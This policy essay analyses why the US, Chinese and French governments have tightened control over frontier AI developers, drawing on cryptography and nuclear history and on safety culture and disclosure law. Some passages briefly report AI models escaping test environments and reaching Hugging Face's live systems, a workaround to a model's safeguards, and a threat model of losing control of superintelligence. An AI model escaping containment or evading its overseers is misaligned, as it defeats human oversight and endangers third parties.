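| Outside pressure | Soon after a foreign restriction or a rival's advance | Firms that foreign governments restrict, or that a rival could buy or copy | Much less |
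| The technology's danger and value | Soon after a jump in what models can do | Whoever has the most capable models | Much the same, once they have capable developers |
| Domestic politics | After a change of leader, a scandal or a quarrel | Firms that have annoyed or alarmed the people in power, in AI or not | Whatever their own politics favours |

The first two causes are hard to separate because a rival's new model is also a jump in capability. They may also not be independent. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) assumes that improving AI becomes an instrument of national power, and that states compete over it for that reason. Its model is a set of hypotheses without data, but if the assumption is right, the technology produces the rivalry, and some of what looks like outside pressure is an indirect effect of the technology. It still makes sense to ask whether a government would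 have taken a particular measure without a rival.

### Did control follow restrictions or capabilities?

The United States cut China off from the best AI chips in October 2022. Nine months later, Beijing finished its first rules for chatbots. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the final text dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that models be accurate, but kept the political limits and security assessments. So Beijing's first move after the chip controls was to loosen its planned rules, apparently because officials wanted Chinese developers to catch up.

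The timing of China's controls on AI researchers, founders and models fits jumps in AI capability better than it fits American restrictions. The controls came in 2025 and 2026. Chinese officials began advising AI researchers to avoid the United States in 2025, the year DeepSeek released R1, and they discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models after Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do. Washington eased its policy on one of Nvidia's better chips in January 2026, yet Beijing blocked the sale of Manus in April and was requiring travel approval at private companies by May.

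But the kind of measure matters as well as the date. A government worried only about what a model can do would have no reason to keep its engineers at home or to stop Meta from buying a start-up. Those measures make sense only if officials care which country benefits from the technology. Capability seems to explain when Beijing acted, and rivalry explains why it chose to require travel approvals and block sales.

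American measures also followed advances in AI capabilities. The June executive order on testing came after Mythos, and the reported request to pause cryptography research came after the models had found weaknesses in encryption. The best test of whether foreign competition leads to tighter control is January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American politicians and investors. That month Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI and called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", mainly by removing rules. Washington did not tighten control over American developers for about another year.

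The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits neither pattern. Domestic politics best explains the timing, since the company had refused a contract term and criticised the department in public. Claude had not suddenly become more dangerous in February 2026, and no foreign government had done anything new to American developers.

Outside pressure does no better at predicting which Chinese firms Beijing controls. Travel approvals and export rules apply to developers whether or not Washington has blacklisted them. Washington tends to blacklist firms that already have security ties, which should have made a link between blacklisting and state control easier to find. Officials chose people for the travel list by how much their work mattered to the country, as the technology explanation would predict.

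In the United States, officials gave Anthropic an order, while OpenAI, whose model was similarly powerful, received a request and agreed to it. Concern about the technology can explain why officials wanted to limit both launches. The harsher treatment of Anthropic could reflect the quarrel, but officials had also reportedly heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and no such report about OpenAI's model became public.

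*Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes Washington's approach as closely mirroring China's, in which the state asserts control. This convergence counts against a purely domestic explanation, because the two countries have very different politics. But it doesn't show whether the cause is the technology or the rivalry, since both governments face both.

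### China's campaign against its technology companies

Beijing has also tightened control over technology companies for reasons that had little to do with outside pressure. In October 2020 Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, and days later officials stopped the share sale of his company Ant. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion renminbi, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. That July the government barred companies that tutored children in core school subjects from making a profit. Officials cited monopoly, financial risk and the burden on families.

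The choice of targets is strong evidence against outside pressure as the cause. Beijing's campaign largely spared Huawei, the Chinese technology company that American sanctions had hurt most. It targeted payments, online shopping, ride-hailing and tutoring companies, which earned most of their money from Chinese consumers. The US government was also concerned about the power of large platforms, and brought monopoly cases against Google and Facebook in the last three months of 2020.

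Foreign rivalry played some part. Chinese regulators opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, apparently because they feared American authorities could get its data. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Beijing used the campaign to push big companies towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. If she is right, competition with the United States influenced what officials wanted from these companies, even if it did not start the campaign.

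China's AI industry would probably have drawn the party's attention even without American chip rules, because it attracts hundreds of millions of users and its models can write political text. The government had overruled some of the country's richest companies before any of them had a frontier model. Anyone who attributes the controls of 2026 to American pressure has to explain why the government would otherwise have left AI developers alone.

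### How Washington lost control of cryptography

A stronger version of the technology explanation is that governments always end up in charge of technologies this powerful. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) compares AI with nuclear power, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and argues that such technologies reach this same outcome by different paths. Cryptography fits this pattern poorly, because the US government spent more than twenty years trying to restrict its civilian use and largely failed.

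Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. Then researchers at Stanford University published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. An NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by the Stanford group might violate the law on arms exports, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Read broadly, that law could treat speaking in public about an algorithm as exporting a weapon. Stanford's lawyer doubted that such a case would survive a free-speech challenge, and the talk went ahead.

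The agency then tried patent law, which lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret. In 1978 it used such orders against George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. Davida risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) notes that the order he received gave no reason or end date and didn't explain how to appeal. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the engineers' order in October.

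The NSA was divided over whether the scrambler was a threat. Its research and communications-security staff thought secrecy was pointless because the technique was already public, while the staff who intercepted foreign messages wanted the order. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal history saying that the director, Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security". Inman also wanted a law restricting cryptographic research, like the one on atomic energy. A *Stanford Magazine* article, quoted by a reader of Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014), called that bill "dead on arrival". Inman got the voluntary review of academic papers instead.

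By the 1990s the government worried mainly that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held a copy of each key, an arrangement called key escrow. Americans could make and use any encryption at home but needed permission to export strong products. *It Came From Planet Clipper* points out that the chip threatened American sales abroad, because foreign customers could buy a local product that Washington could not unlock.

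*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that this commercial objection ended key escrow. That is uncertain because privacy campaigners also fought the policy and a researcher found a flaw in the chip in 1994. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* credits a broader shift among policymakers, who came to see strong encryption as good for the economy, internet security and civil liberties. By 2000 the administration had relaxed the export controls and stopped trying to control encryption at home, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*.

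Technology explains the attempts at state control well, since they began when civilians discovered something the NSA had wanted to keep to itself. Domestic politics better explains how those attempts turned out. Outside pressure is the weakest explanation, because the Cold War was not enough to get Inman the law he wanted, and in the 1990s foreign competition became an argument for less state control.

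Grogan knows that cryptography spread "beyond regulatory reach", and his claim holds only because he limits it to "national security applications". Governments do decide which codes their own armies use, which is relevant to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. But it doesn't follow that officials will decide what developers can sell to everyone else, and cryptography is a clear counterexample to that stronger claim. Still, documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had been secretly working to weaken commercial encryption, which suggests that an agency that loses a public fight over control may look for less public ways to get it.

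Frontier AI is easier to control than cryptography in one important respect, because a developer needs tens of thousands of scarce chips in buildings that officials can easily find, while a mathematician could work on codes with a pencil. Published weights, however, spread much as encryption software did.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

Mistral, a leading French developer, has built steadily closer ties with France's defence ministry, even though no foreign government has cut it off from chips. If the rivalry between the United States and China were the main cause of such ties, Mistral should have stayed further from its government than American and Chinese developers have from theirs.

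France's armed forces ministry published an AI strategy in March 2024 and set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, that May. The military budget law for 2024 to 2030 sets aside €2 billion for defence AI, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale. In March 2025 AMIAD and Mistral agreed to work together on robotics and on models that run inside military equipment, and to turn some of the results into products for the armed forces (Ministère des Armées, 2025, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche*). The ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement that December, which also covers bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission (Reuters report in The Star, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). It lasts three years and lets the forces run the models on their own computers (Army Recognition, *France Deploys Mistral AI Across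 Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*).

French officials gave two main reasons for creating AMIAD. Its director told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale in January 2025 that AI was a true technological break in every application that interested the armed forces. The other reason, according to Airbus (2025), which works with AMIAD, was to master these technologies and "avoid dependence on other nations". Mistral also cites France's technological independence in *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

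The American order of June 2026 showed that the worry about dependence was reasonable. It cut off the European Union's own cybersecurity agency, and Brussels had to discuss access with the White House (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for AI sovereignty (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

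One week after the order, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", on a level with nuclear deterrence. Despite the timing, this probably wasn't a reply to Washington. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) cites the need to be ready for a major war by 2030 and the slowness of ordinary purchasing procedures, which European law lets the ministry bypass under the new status. It doesn't mention the order. By then France had been building up its defence AI for more than two years, and the American order at most sped this up.

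Nearly all of this is state purchasing and support. The minister's decision covers AI in systems that use or suppress force, and Mistral's agreements, as publicly described, give officials no say over what it releases or where its staff travel. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 and that Microsoft has agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity, which still relies on American chips. Closeness to the French state can also hurt a company. Arcadia, a French military AI programme that includes Mistral, failed to win European funding because it seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

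The French case therefore supports the technology explanation for military purchases, together with a fear of relying on others. That fear is a form of outside pressure, but it is largely a fear of relying on an ally, and it began before the ally had done anything. France has not adopted the two rivals' travel approvals or emergency release orders. It may have less reason to because it isn't in a race with either of them, or Mistral's models may not yet be good enough to guard so closely. One country with one developer is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

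### Companies that invoke China

Developers also invoke the rivalry when they lobby the government. Abiri collects what they told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws on AI could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and also appealed to national security. Anthropic warned that an energy shortage could force American developers to move abroad, and said that authoritarian governments were already courting them.

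The tactic predates the chip controls. In notes he prepared for his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

This is good evidence that companies use the China argument, but weaker evidence that it influences policy. Trump had repealed Biden's order before these submissions arrived, so his administration needed little persuading. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but Congress did not enact it. Not every developer asked only for lighter rules, since Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. A company that benefits from the China argument can also sincerely believe it.

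Rivalry can thus bring a developer closer to the state while reducing the state's control over it. The developer offers officials early access, technical help and models for the armed forces. In return it hopes for contracts, energy and protection from binding rules. Officials see much more of the company but have fewer legal means to compel it. OpenAI's proposal for a voluntary partnership followed this pattern, as did the September 2026 accord, under which the developers promised to supervise themselves.

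The bargain is risky for the developer. A company that has told officials for years that its models could decide a contest between nations cannot easily object when those officials treat the models as strategic assets. The June order cited national security, which developers had also cited when they asked for lighter rules.

### Facts that fit none of the explanations

Beijing makes leading engineers ask permission to go abroad, reportedly to prevent leaks, yet it has promised automatic licences for publishing open models that foreigners can copy and study. If it feared what the models could do, or feared helping a rival, we would expect it to restrict the models at least as tightly as the engineers. Officials may think that the valuable knowledge is in people's heads and that open models win China influence abroad, but this is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with their reported worries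 about hacking.

The US government's behaviour is just as inconsistent. In January 2026 it eased restrictions on selling powerful chips to China, and in June it barred citizens of allied countries from using two American models. Fear of China would not explain the chip decision, and neither would fear of the technology, since developers use those chips to train and run models. Domestic politics might, because Nvidia wanted the sales. But domestic politics can explain almost any decision after the fact, and nobody seems to have used it to predict any of these measures.

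The September accord is also hard to reconcile with the technology explanation. AI models had broken out of test environments that summer. If danger drove control, binding rules should have followed, but the White House settled for promises. Competition with China can explain why it was lenient in September, but the same competition then has to explain why it was strict in June.

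## What does closer state control do to safety work inside a developer?

Frontier developers employ people to find out whether a model could help with an attack, deceive its users or escape the company's control. How much difference they make depends on the developer's safety culture, meaning the habits and incentives that determine whether staff report hazards and whether those reports can stop work. A government that takes over some of a developer's decisions can improve or worsen that culture.

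Closer state control can limit who does safety work. The American export order of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including any whose job was to make those models safer. Security clearances also reduce the number of people who can do the work, and they make speaking out riskier, because an engineer who reveals classified work may go to prison, while one who complains to a journalist about an ordinary product may lose a job.

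A government can also change what counts as a hazard. Engineers usually take safety to mean preventing accidents and misuse, but a defence ministry may take it to mean not losing to a rival, which makes any delay a danger. Even when officials do want to prevent misuse, their definition can leave out other hazards. The White House's testing order of June 2026 covers models that are unusually good at hacking, so a model that deceived its developers but was bad at hacking would fall outside it.

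AI developers have worked under close state controls too briefly to show much about the effects, but nuclear engineers worked under them for decades during the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

### The agency that promoted nuclear power and policed it

In 1954 Congress ended the US government's monopoly on atomic technology and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, an official history (Walker 2000), attributes the hurry to develop civilian power mainly to fear of falling behind other countries, since America had no urgent need for more electricity. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, had warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

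In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts replied that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The AEC refused to show their report to Michigan's governor. In August it voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. One commissioner in the majority said that waiting for the answers "might delay a very important program". Murray, who had warned of the race and had already told Congress about the experts' doubts, voted against approval. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no dangerous amount of radiation was released.

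The AEC behaved similarly when tests in late 1970 and early 1971 cast doubt on the emergency cooling of ordinary reactors. In a model with a core 9 inches long, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the original coolant. A real core was 144 inches long and the model differed in other ways, so the result was only a warning. The AEC kept the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were pressing it to issue licences faster, and it was asking President Nixon to support a new breeder reactor. It had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder development.

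Walker acknowledges that the AEC took safety seriously, basing its rules on the best science of the time and imposing some of them against the industry's wishes. But he argues that officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than to assume that anyone would build the reactors. They were also overwhelmed, since the regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970 while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%.

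The government also removed a financial reason for private companies to hold back. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant in progress unless the government helped insure against accidents, because private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress added $500 million in coverage, and the industry went ahead. A government that shielded AI developers from lawsuits to win a race would be doing something similar.

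On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and separate agencies for regulation and development began work in January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025). Critics had compared the AEC's handling of both jobs to a fox guarding a henhouse. Nixon had wanted a new agency for a different reason, which was to license nuclear plants faster.

### Two fires at Rocky Flats

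Civilian reactors had public critics and, from 1957, public hearings, but the AEC's weapons plants had neither. Rocky Flats, outside Denver, processed plutonium for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. Contractors, beginning with Dow Chemical, ran it for the government, and it often employed more than 5,000 people, according to *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*.

A fire in 1957 released plutonium from the Rocky Flats plant. The government told neither the public nor the state of Colorado, and at the time it would not confirm that the plant handled plutonium. Albright and O'Neill argue in *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats* that the plant also failed to learn from the fire, and that this led to a worse one in 1969. An Air Force general at the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that if firefighters had not contained the second fire, "hundreds of square miles" might have been exposed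 to radiation. The plant's emergency planner told investigators that he needed no plans for damage outside the site because serious contamination there was impossible.

Most people in Denver knew little about the plant until independent scientists found plutonium beyond its boundary after the 1969 fire, according to the campaign group Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship. A state health study later concluded that the releases had done little harm to the public, though it did not cover the plant's workers. Secrecy therefore seems to have made a disaster more likely but not to have caused one. Albright and O'Neill also blame the plant's emphasis on production, which is hard to separate from secrecy because secrecy let managers put production first without outside objection.

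Secrecy could hide dangers from workers as well as neighbours. For much of the Cold War, uranium workers at another government plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, did not know that their jobs exposed them to plutonium.

### Why the navy's reactors did better

The US Navy has run reactors in secret and for military purposes since the 1950s, with a very good safety record. It had 97 of them in December 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which examined the loss of a space shuttle, counted more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident and held the programme up as an example to NASA. (Two nuclear-powered submarines sank in the 1960s, but the board does not treat either loss as a reactor accident.)

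Admiral Hyman Rickover built the naval reactor programme jointly inside the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was also responsible for Rocky Flats. The reactor programme and Rocky Flats faced the same Soviet rival, so military secrecy cannot explain why the reactor programme had a much better safety record.

Admiral Bowman (2003), the programme's director, told Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* that when engineers disagreed, staff put both sides to him directly and he gave the minority view the same weight as the majority's. About 50 people reported directly to him. He said, "we do not let funding or schedule concerns outweigh sound technical judgment." A director serves for eight years, so a single late ship is unlikely to end his career. Bowman was praising his own programme, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also admired its habit of asking for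 bad news. The board thought it crucial that the people responsible for the safety requirements were separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

| | Civilian reactors under the AEC | Rocky Flats | Naval reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | New plants, quickly | Plutonium parts for bombs | Ships that would run for decades |
| Who could stop work | Commissioners eager to see plants built | Managers under pressure to produce | A director with an eight-year term |
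| Who faced the danger | Neighbours | Workers and neighbours | The ship's own crew |

The director of the navy's reactor programme both ran it and answered for its safety, so combining the two jobs does not always lead to bad decisions. But the navy had much stronger reasons to be careful, because its sailors slept near the reactors. Its ships also visit more than 150 foreign ports, and many of those ports would probably turn them away after an accident.

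It is unclear how much of this an AI developer could copy. A speaker from the naval programme warned a safety board that the programme's lessons might not transfer to organisations with other missions and cultures, according to a Department of Energy transcript. Bell (2005) argued that Rickover's system could never have suited the space shuttle. Frontier AI seems an even worse fit. The navy may run a class of ships for more than 50 years, whereas developers replace their best models within months. Naval engineers also know what a failing reactor looks like, but AI developers often can't tell whether a model has become dangerous.

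### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic cited that uncertainty as one reason for abandoning its best-known safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

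Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now lists the measures it will take whatever its competitors do, and separately the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

Anthropic (2026) says its tests were too ambiguous to establish how risky its models were. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that they could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also says that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth".

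Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that promises to pause made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

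Anthropic's change to its safety rule took effect on the day that Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum over military use. There is no good evidence that the two were connected. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon when it explained the change, and Amodei refused Hegseth's terms two days later. Anthropic did not mention China either, and the competitors that worried it presumably included other American developers. Commercial competition can apparently weaken a safety rule without any order from officials.

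Private competition seems to have raised standards in 2023 and lowered them in 2026. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of the same policy, and that the policy pushed Anthropic itself to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

This is the best recent evidence for giving governments more power over AI developers. If no company can stop alone without falling behind, only a government can make them all stop. But the US government was more interested in competitiveness at the time, so more control over Anthropic would not have restored the pause unless the government's priorities had changed too.

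### Would a government-led project be safer?

Some people want to combine American AI development into a single national project, like the Manhattan Project. One advantage would be better protection from theft. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A thief could strip a stolen model of its safeguards, and a developer whose work keeps leaking has less time to be cautious before rivals catch up. A government could also test models against attack methods it keeps secret, and halt development without worrying that another American company would overtake it.

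Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt this idea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A single project would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain several competing projects. It might pool the companies' chips and gain a long enough lead to slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response and try harder to steal the work. Politicians would also find it hard to pause a project whose purpose was to beat China.

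The research note also says that competitors have reasons to examine each other's models, and that a single project would leave fewer outside experts able to expose malpractice. Events in June 2026 give this some support, because the report of a way around Fable's safeguards is said to have come from another American company. A national project would have no domestic competitor to report its faults or gain from exaggerating them. Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give so few people so much power.

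In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing at all to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. For that to happen, the system would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene. But at that speed its own engineers would have very little time to work out how to control it, and the race would draw money and people away from control research. Both effects would make losing control more likely, and the system's military power would make it more disastrous.

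They give an example of how fear of a rival can override fear of an accident. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they think domination by China is as bad as losing control, they will build one.

An agreement that China would hold back could change that decision. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back:

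*value of holding back = 10p*

*value of racing = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a little trust is enough. But this result depends heavily on the lone racer's small payoff. If a lone racer could expect 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above 50%. If it could expect more than 10, both states would race whatever they believed about each other, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

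The argument has two weaknesses. First, it treats a state as one decision-maker, yet Katzke and Futerman warn that superintelligence would give enormous domestic power to the few people who controlled it. Those people might want to race even if their country would be better off holding back. Second, the argument applies only if AI brings a sudden and decisive military advantage, which they assume for the sake of argument. If the gains are gradual, a crash programme is harder to justify, but officials may still press developers to hurry for ordinary military or economic reasons. The pressure on developers in 2026 looked more like this. Still, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

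### Staff who left over military work

The most direct testimony about defence work inside AI developers comes from people who resigned over it. Oreskovic (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, announced in March 2026 that she was leaving because of its Pentagon agreement. According to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, she said that autonomous killing and surveillance without judicial oversight "deserved more deliberation than they got", and that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026) notes in a correction that she was not a researcher. She objected to how the company had made its decision and did not say that it had weakened its safety tests.

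Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months asking for stronger restrictions on military use and left after Google signed its classified agreement. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 600 employees had opposed the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that nobody evaluated the framework he proposed. If he is right, Google's staff could object freely but had little power to stop the deal.

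Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left because of existing military contracts, not because of a speculative AI apocalypse. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, made the complaint most relevant to safety culture. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of the interviews, he told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for the company to use AI responsibly in classified military work or to develop superintelligence safely.

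Liguori also told the BBC that people at Google feared reprisals and felt watched. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Even if she is right, the state may not be the cause. She said her contract in principle forbade her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and a private company can impose such a rule even if it has no military customers.

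This is thin evidence about the effect of state control. It comes from four people at two large companies that chose to work for the Pentagon, and people who resign in protest probably differ from those who stay. The four mostly objected to how the armed forces might use the models. None is reported to have said that officials suppressed a hazard report or made the company skip a test. Resignations could still weaken safety culture later if the people most willing to object leave.

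A Chinese engineer may find it harder to object by leaving. Beijing's travel approvals apply to people with important skills, so someone who quits DeepSeek in protest might still need permission to take a job abroad. Without testimony from inside the companies, we can only guess whether this makes Chinese staff quieter about hazards. In the one reported case of Chinese officials influencing a developer's research, they encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for industrial reasons, not to make its models safer, and this delayed a model.

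Comparing teams that do classified work with teams that don't, within one developer, would give better evidence. If staff on the classified teams reported fewer problems with similar models, or if their reports delayed fewer releases, secrecy or military deadlines would be a plausible reason. Outsiders would need the developer's internal records to make that comparison, and the government's permission to see those from the classified teams.

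## What can outsiders still learn about the developers' models?

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from the developers, who can leave things out. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just under two in a private version of the report, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public knows about the difference because Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both versions.

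The public has five main sources, and a government could restrict or improve each of them.

| Source | An example from 2026 | How state control could narrow it | How state control could widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models | OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, with tests by the evaluator Apollo Research | Officials keep results on hacking or weapons secret | A law requires a report for every new model |
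| Incident reports | OpenAI's account of its models breaking into another company | Incidents involving military customers stay secret | A law requires developers to report accidents |
| Outside evaluations | METR's work inside Anthropic | Foreign testers need a licence or a clearance | Officials order developers to let testers in |
| Published research | Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography | Officials ask for delay or silence | Public grants require publication |
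| Downloadable weights | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Open release needs an export licence | Governments pay for open models |

Incident reports depend heavily on the developer's candour. In July OpenAI disclosed that several models, running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test, had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could have noticed the break-in and reported it. If a model had misbehaved on a classified military network, everyone who knew might have been legally required to keep it secret.

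### What governments can keep secret

Under the executive order that has governed American classification since 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produced it for the government. They can't classify a developer's own discovery about its model just because the discovery is dangerous, but they can classify their own tests of that model and anything the developer does under a secret contract.

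Nuclear weapons data is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it no matter who produces it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions testing the models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration but gives little detail about the results.

Secrecy orders on inventions can apply to private work, and George Davida received one in 1978. But the Patent Office issues them on patent applications, so a developer can avoid one by not applying for a patent. They are therefore a weak tool against companies that already keep their best training methods as trade secrets.

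Export rules have a wider reach, and they discourage the limited, confidential sharing that outside evaluation depends on. An engineer who explains an unpublished, controlled method to one French colleague may need a licence, but anyone who posts the same method publicly online generally doesn't, because the rules exempt published technology. Apollo Research began in London, and the AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Under another order like the one on Fable and Mythos in June 2026, British testers would need the US government's permission to test an American model for dangers.

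Chinese officials have more room to restrict what outsiders learn. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology secrets whose disclosure could harm national security or interests, and it has no comparable limit based on who owns the information. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval. Rules from the same year forbid people to pass unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer whose model found a flaw in an American browser could tell the browser's maker, but not the British institute.

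### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires much more disclosure to officials than to the public. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU generally has to keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Officials have to protect the company's trade secrets, so most of this information does not have to be made public.

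California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year.

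Federal secrecy rules override California's requirements where the two conflict. A developer may redact what it must to protect national security or comply with federal law, though it has to describe the redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The California law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required a particular test to be kept secret, the developer could lawfully leave that test out of its public report.

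The EU law has no exception for another country's secrecy rules. If the AI Office asks how a model finds software flaws, and Washington requires a licence to share that technology, the developer can apply for the licence, refuse to answer and risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or withdraw the model from Europe. A Chinese developer could face the same choice if it needed Beijing's approval to answer. No such case seems to have reached a court.

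A collision is less likely because the AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and mostly leaves out models that a company develops but never puts on the market. Outsiders may most want to know about these models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

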